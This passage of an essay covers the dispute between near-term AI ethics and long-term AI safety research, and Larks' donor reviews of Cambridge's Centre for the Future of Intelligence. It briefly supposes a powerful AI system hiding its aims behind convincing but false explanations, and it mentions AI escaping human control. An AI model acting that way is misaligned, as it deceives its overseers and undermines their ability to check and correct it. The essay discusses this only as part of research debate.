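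The strength of the argument depends on what "long-term" means. If it means a few decades, present choices matter because laws and institutions often last that long. If it means centuries, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, the argument needs a reason why the effects wouldn't fade. A Cambridge article, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, suggests that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together "lock in" far more extreme inequality. This is plausible over decades, but people have overturned many unequal societies.

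Surveillance is a stronger example because it could prevent the overturning. A government that could watch everyone might find its opponents before they could organise. If such a government lasted indefinitely, it would be an existential catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and it might not require superintelligence. Habryka's objection therefore applies to the example of the retrained lorry drivers, but not to every near-term issue.

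### Whether a shared topic has a shared solution

Problems with the same name can need different solutions. If a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, she wants to know which facts counted against her and what she could change. An engineer who suspects a powerful system of hiding its aims needs to look inside it, because the system might give a convincing but false explanation. A law that guaranteed loan applicants an answer would not give the engineer a way to inspect the system.

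Habryka doubted that a law could achieve even the first of these. He wrote that a program that decides on loans has no principled reasons, "merely a mass of correlations" between people's past spending and their later reliability. He expected such a rule to be meaningless or harmful, since nobody had defined explainability well enough to regulate it. He was equally unimpressed by the rule that a human must make every decision to kill. He quoted Bostrom, who had asked how much anyone would gain if a 19-year-old in an office had to press a red button whenever an instruction to fire appeared on a screen.

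These are good objections to careless rules. But the bridging article didn't explicitly recommend a law on explainability, as Habryka admitted, and researchers can share tools even if they don't have a common solution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI ethics and safety researchers now both use autoencoders, programs that learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to study bias in what a system has learned, and safety researchers use them to find concepts inside it that people can interpret. Work on the loan program could therefore help the engineer, but only if somebody does the further research.

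A harder objection concerns priorities. Habryka quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who warned that people can claim some effect on the distant future for almost any project. Unemployment might slow economic growth, slower growth might make countries more hostile, and hostility might make an arms race harder to prevent. If each of those three steps had a one in ten chance of following from the last, the whole chain would have a one in a thousand chance. Yudkowsky wanted people to look for the work with the greatest effect, and a possible link to the distant future isn't enough to show that a project qualifies.

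The bridging article doesn't answer this, because it describes connections without comparing their size. Whittlestone's application gives a partial answer, which is that the first person to properly study a question hardly anyone has studied may learn a lot for little money. That is a good reason to pay one researcher for a year, but not to divide a large budget equally between the two kinds of work.

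### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed a way for the two sides to work together without settling their disagreements. Matthijs Maas was at CSER, and Charlotte Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement decide what to do without agreeing on why, as the countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Stix and Maas recommend it where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

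They suggest four areas of AI policy where people with near-term and long-term concerns could work together: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that watches and steers citizens. For example, someone who wants to protect people's privacy now could support the same law limiting this technology as someone who wants to stop a future government from fixing its values permanently.

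Stix and Maas use historical cases to show that unity helps. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped bring about the treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that left people with a caricature of the field. These cases make it plausible that officials will treat quarrelling experts as one more set of interest groups, though they are few and selected, and the missile treaty surely had other causes.

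Habryka had the opposite worry, that the bridging article would draw long-term concerns into an existing fight by tying them to disputes over jobs. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who compares politics to a tug-of-war and advises anyone who wants to improve policy to pull the rope sideways, towards changes on which few people have taken sides. The risk is serious with unemployment, which has long divided political parties, but much smaller with rules for publishing AI research.

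Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. For example, the two sides might both support withholding dangerous research, then disagree when a company uses the rule to keep its best system to itself. An early agreement may also end a discussion that would have produced a better policy. And if the parties agree only that developers should be "responsible", their agreement is as empty as the many principles Whittlestone had criticised.

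### The quarrel since 2023

The dispute grew more bitter in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It gathered over 30,000 signatures and drew strong criticism, much of it from people working on present harms. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Bristow and colleagues (2023) wrote that both sides were arguing against stereotypes of each other. The main substantive difference they identified was how likely people thought AI was to escape human control. They also agreed with a common complaint from the critics that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

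Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cited the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, as a warning. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggested a limit no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. With eight billion people at risk, even that limit would mean an expected loss of 800 lives.

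Price foresaw the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. He answered that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that leading scientists in the field take them seriously. His argument is a strong one against ignoring extinction, but a much weaker one for studying both kinds of risk together, because a donor who accepted it might reasonably give everything to preventing the biggest disaster. Price answered that governments have to regulate both kinds, and that a joined-up approach reduces the risk of "inefficient specialisation", but he gave no evidence of how much it would save.

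Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed that the two sides plot every risk on one chart by likelihood and impact, as companies do. They doubted that everyone would take part. The linguist Emily Bender had said that people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those concerned with current harms, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had linked their ideas to eugenics. A shared chart is unlikely to persuade people who distrust the other side's motives that much.

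*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how far apart the two fields are by analysing 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact depended on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of that dependence has little to do with the divide. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

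Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how much papers in each field engage with the other. They had an AI model classify 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, and checked a sample themselves. About 95 per cent did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 59 papers connected the two sets of problems while taking the other side's views seriously, and 32 were mainly attacks on the other side. Much of this lack of engagement may be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on biased loan decisions has no particular need to discuss superintelligence. The totals combine several years of papers, so they indicate the size of the gap but not whether it was narrowing.

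The 59 papers show where the two fields overlap. Nearly a third dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the papers that ignored the other field, and many applied a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values an AI system should follow. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field.

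## How Larks' reviews for donors judged the centre

For each year from 2016 to 2021, a forum author called Larks reviewed different groups' research on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote for people deciding where to donate. He had a background in institutional investment and compared his task to that of a stock analyst or of GiveWell, which rates global health charities.

### What Larks measured

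Larks reviewed the groups one at a time, writing a few sentences on each of the year's relevant papers. Where he could get the figures, he compared the work with what the group had spent. He also divided each group's reserves by its next annual budget to see how urgently it needed money. In 2020, for example, Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had about $600,000 and planned to spend $400,000 the following year, so it could last a year and a half without new donations.

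He mostly left out talks, media work and advice to officials because papers were easier to measure and he thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. He considered outreach to the general public on AI policy "probably negative in expectation". He thought governments would not pass a useful law until leading researchers agreed on one, and that campaigning for regulation might turn those researchers against safety if it reminded them of the ignorant opposition to genetically modified food.

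Larks was also sceptical of work on near-term issues. He thought self-driving cars could cause only local tragedies, which their makers had good reason to prevent. He found worries about unemployment exaggerated and called concerns about algorithmic bias "essentially political", though he saw some connection between bias and the problem of teaching machines human values. By 2018 he also found that fewer papers on strategy changed his mind. CFI published a great deal on ethics, policy and strategy, so these standards put it at a disadvantage.

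Readers in the field admired the reviews. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint, who also wrote about alignment research, was impressed that Larks drew conclusions about where individuals might give, which Flint thought much harder than summarising papers. A commenter on Flint's post considered strategy research important but had learned little from most of it, and concluded that useful work of this kind was "just ultra difficult". This difficulty may explain why strategy papers received low marks. If so, weak papers are a poor reason to abandon the subject, though a donor might still prefer to fund research that more often succeeds.

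### The verdicts, year by year

CFI opened in October 2016, so it had little research to review that year. Readers welcomed *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* as a guide for donors and an overview of papers from two older groups, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Californian Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical work on alignment. In 2017 Larks gave six groups their own headings, including CSER but not CFI.

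CFI had no entry in 2018 either. Larks listed the AI race paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh under other research. He credited it with a new argument for openly confronting talk of a race but found much of its reasoning familiar. That criticism seems fair, since Bostrom and two colleagues had already published a mathematical model of an AI race.

The 2019 review listed three papers under CFI. Larks called Whittlestone and colleagues' paper on ethical principles "certainly a big improvement over the typical article on the subject". Another paper surveyed the features of AI systems that matter for safety, such as whether a system can modify itself or influence its own reward. Some of these features were new to Larks.

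He was harder on the bridging article. He agreed with Habryka that its supposedly long-term examples were really short-term issues. He found no compelling reason in it to think that near-term issues had much in common with existential risk. But he wondered if he was being too harsh, since Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh might have been trying to make the two camps allies rather than arguing that they were natural allies.

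In 2020 Larks chose eight CFI papers as the most relevant to AI safety, and tagged five of them as near-term. One of the five warned that people who supervise a reliable system become complacent and stop checking it. Three others dealt with ethical design for engineers, literary criticism as a guide to making AI transparent, and ways to explain AI to people outside the company that built it. He described these four but did not assess them beyond the near-term tag.

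In the fifth, *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal argued that people mostly portray intelligent machines as white, in colour or ethnicity. Larks answered that one could about as plausibly complain if robots were black, since "robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labour. His answer works for the colour of a machine's casing but doesn't address the ethnicity of the characters.

He found more value in the other three. He wrote that Whittlestone and Ovadya's paper on openness focused on near-term issues, but that its principle "clearly matters for the big issue". He supposed that the Animal-AI tests might help systems cope with unfamiliar situations. The last paper used an algorithm to trace trends in AI research, and Larks picked out its finding that safety papers about a technique tend to peak after interest in the technique itself does.

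He also reported that CFI ranked third for non-technical AI safety work in Riedel and Deibel's count of citations from 2016 to 2020. He gave CSER the same rank, so either the two tied or one of the ranks was a mistake.

CFI had no entry of its own in 2021, but under other research Larks reviewed *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19*, in which Cave and others accepted that AI could help in a pandemic. They pointed out that such systems often need a lot of personal data, take over decisions that experts used to make, and can be hard to understand. A system built in a hurry might therefore harm patients or lose the public's trust. They wanted developers to follow the established principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and treating people fairly.

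Larks tagged the paper as near-term and found it "pretty unconvincing", because none of the harms seemed significant compared with the pandemic. If a program could save lives by diagnosing covid from the sound of a cough, he wrote, it would be wrong to ban it because some people have no smartphone. He was right, but Cave and his co-authors were asking how to use such programs well, not whether to ban them. Some of their concerns also matter to someone who only wants to save lives. For instance, a cough test that often missed the disease in older people would send infected people home to their families with a false all-clear.

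### Who got the credit for joint papers

Larks generally listed a paper under its first author's institution and noted which other groups had contributed. In 2020 at least six papers with CFI co-authors were listed under other institutions: four under CSER, one under Bostrom's institute, and one, on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims, under OpenAI.

The four papers under CSER were among ten in that entry. One was a response to the European Commission's consultation on AI. Larks thought that it mostly covered near-term issues but that some of its proposals might help in the long run. He found interesting points in a second paper, on cooperation between cultures, especially China and the West, but thought it contained more urging than analysis. He complained that the third, on ethics in the pandemic, had no specific examples of problems with AI. The fourth proposed breaking down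 the risk from an AI system into the system's capability, its generality and how far people can control it.

That year he also thought CSER had become noticeably more productive and focused. In 2019 he had judged it too unfocused to deserve donations for work on AI risk. CFI's researchers may have contributed to the improvement, but he was not enthusiastic about any of the four joint papers.

Larks reviewed Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on the four scales under Bostrom's institute, and it did not persuade him. He argued that people group things to summarise them, and he knew of no confusion that the new scales would clear up. He thought even the paper's main example worked against it, because Etzioni would have understood Bostrom better if he had simply assumed that Bostrom was a typical "long-term" thinker. This is a good objection to the example, but it does not address Prunkl and Whittlestone's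 worry that the old labels lead researchers to neglect surveillance.

People also moved between the two centres. Larks reported in 2020 that Whittlestone had joined CSER from CFI, where he thought she had "produced some of their best work". When Larks remarked in 2018 on CSER's sudden rise in output, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that most of its researchers had started only in 2016 and that journals were slow. He added that he had spent much of 2016 and 2017 getting CFI running. This reduced CSER's paper count without adding to CFI's.

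### Whether existential risk was the right measure

Larks didn't claim to judge everything these groups did, and he warned readers that their priorities might differ from his if they cared about other causes too. *The Whiteness of AI* was never meant to prevent human extinction, so its failure to do so doesn't show whether it was good research. A donor who wanted to know whether CFI was improving public debate or medical ethics would have learned little from his reviews.

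Larks' measure was still reasonable for his readers. CFI's founders had told effective altruists in 2015 that the long-term safety of AI would be at the core of the centre's work. Five years later, Larks looked for the CFI papers most relevant to safety, and more than half of those he found were about near-term issues. Including the joint papers he filed elsewhere would only partly change this result, since much of that work was near-term too.

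Larks did not rule a group out for doing near-term work. In 2019 he decided to donate again to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded at Berkeley, although he thought a considerable part of its research was near-term. He chose it because it was one of the few places where a small donor could fund technical safety work. Russell and Bostrom, whose institute Larks consistently praised, also led two of CFI's spokes. Larks treated CFI as a Cambridge organisation, so his verdict applies much more to the hub than to the network the founders had described.

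### Whether near-term work carries over

Some people defend near-term work by saying it introduces newcomers to the larger dangers. Larks thought this was slightly dishonest and could backfire. He cited a paper that rejected a precautionary approach to AI after rebutting weak arguments about unemployment. He suggested that the strong arguments would have been harder to dismiss if people hadn't made the weak ones. He also repeated a speculation that companies could deflect worries about extinction by pointing to their work on privacy.

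These objections apply to using near-term issues as advertising. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a different claim, that near-term work is itself useful later, and Larks's comments on particular papers often support that claim. He didn't think fake video and audio were very important, but he wrote that Ovadya and Whittlestone's advice on releasing research on them could help build habits that would apply to much more advanced AI. He made a similar point about the response to the European Commission.

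He could have made it for the paper on complacency too. A person who approves a reliable program's decisions without reading them would probably do the same with a far more capable system, and missing an error might then be much more serious. The study of research trends is less encouraging, because if safety work on a technique tends to come after the technique has peaked, some of it will arrive when developers are already moving on.

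Larks and the centre were therefore closer on rules for publishing research and on human oversight than their general statements suggest. They were furthest apart on bias and unemployment, which he doubted were serious problems even in the short term. Because they disagreed about present harms as well as the future, evidence that near-term work helps with long-term problems would not settle the matter.

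### Whether influence on government counts

A count of papers would not have included Cave's influence on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It would also have missed some of CSER's work. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) describes keynote talks by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's help in drafting safety projects for the Partnership on AI, an industry body. Larks noted CSER's meetings with parliamentarians that year and said he was unsure how to judge their value.

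His uncertainty was reasonable. A civil servant may praise an adviser whose ideas would have reached the government anyway, and a group's list of meetings shows that it tried to influence policy, but not whether it succeeded. But leaving influence out means assuming it was worth nothing, which is also a guess. On this measure, a centre that had helped to write a good law would look worse than one that had published two unimportant papers.

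Larks's strongest objection was to outreach aimed at the general public. Much of CFI's policy work was advice to officials, and he believed that governments make technical policy by consulting outside experts. By 2021 he was praising some work of this kind. He thought the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which Whittlestone was about to join, was "unusually skilful" at bringing researchers' ideas to the British government. He also praised a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, which had a CSER co-author, for being more realistic about how to bring about change than many earlier policy papers.

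Such work is hard to score, as the European Union's AI law shows. Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others commented on the draft in 2021. Larks noticed that it regulated particular uses of AI and largely exempted general systems, and he doubted that anyone would fix this later because the EU often leaves faulty rules alone. But legislators changed the draft before passing it, and the 2024 law places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Early work on the law therefore looks more worthwhile than Larks expected, though many groups lobbied over the law and nobody can say how much the Cambridge comment contributed.

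### What a donor's verdict can say about CFI

Larks' entries on CFI in 2019 and 2020 contain no budget, reserves figure or donation link, all of which he gave for many other groups. He never compared CFI's output with its spending, though such comparisons were the purpose of his reviews. In each of those years he sent drafts to about a dozen organisations for comment, but CFI was not on either list. He did not mention CFI when he explained where he would give his own money.

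Larks' silence is weak evidence about the centre's quality. Leverhulme had promised CFI ten years of funding, so a small donation would have made little difference to it. Larks took the same view of DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety research he admired but which he thought individual donors could not usefully support. Donors needed to know what CFI would do with additional money, and even complete figures would have shown only what it had achieved per pound on average.

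Small donors could still pay for particular work at CFI through the Long-Term Future Fund, which agreed in August 2019 to pay Whittlestone's salary there for a year. Later that year Larks decided to give to the fund for the first time, because it reached small projects that individuals could not find for themselves.
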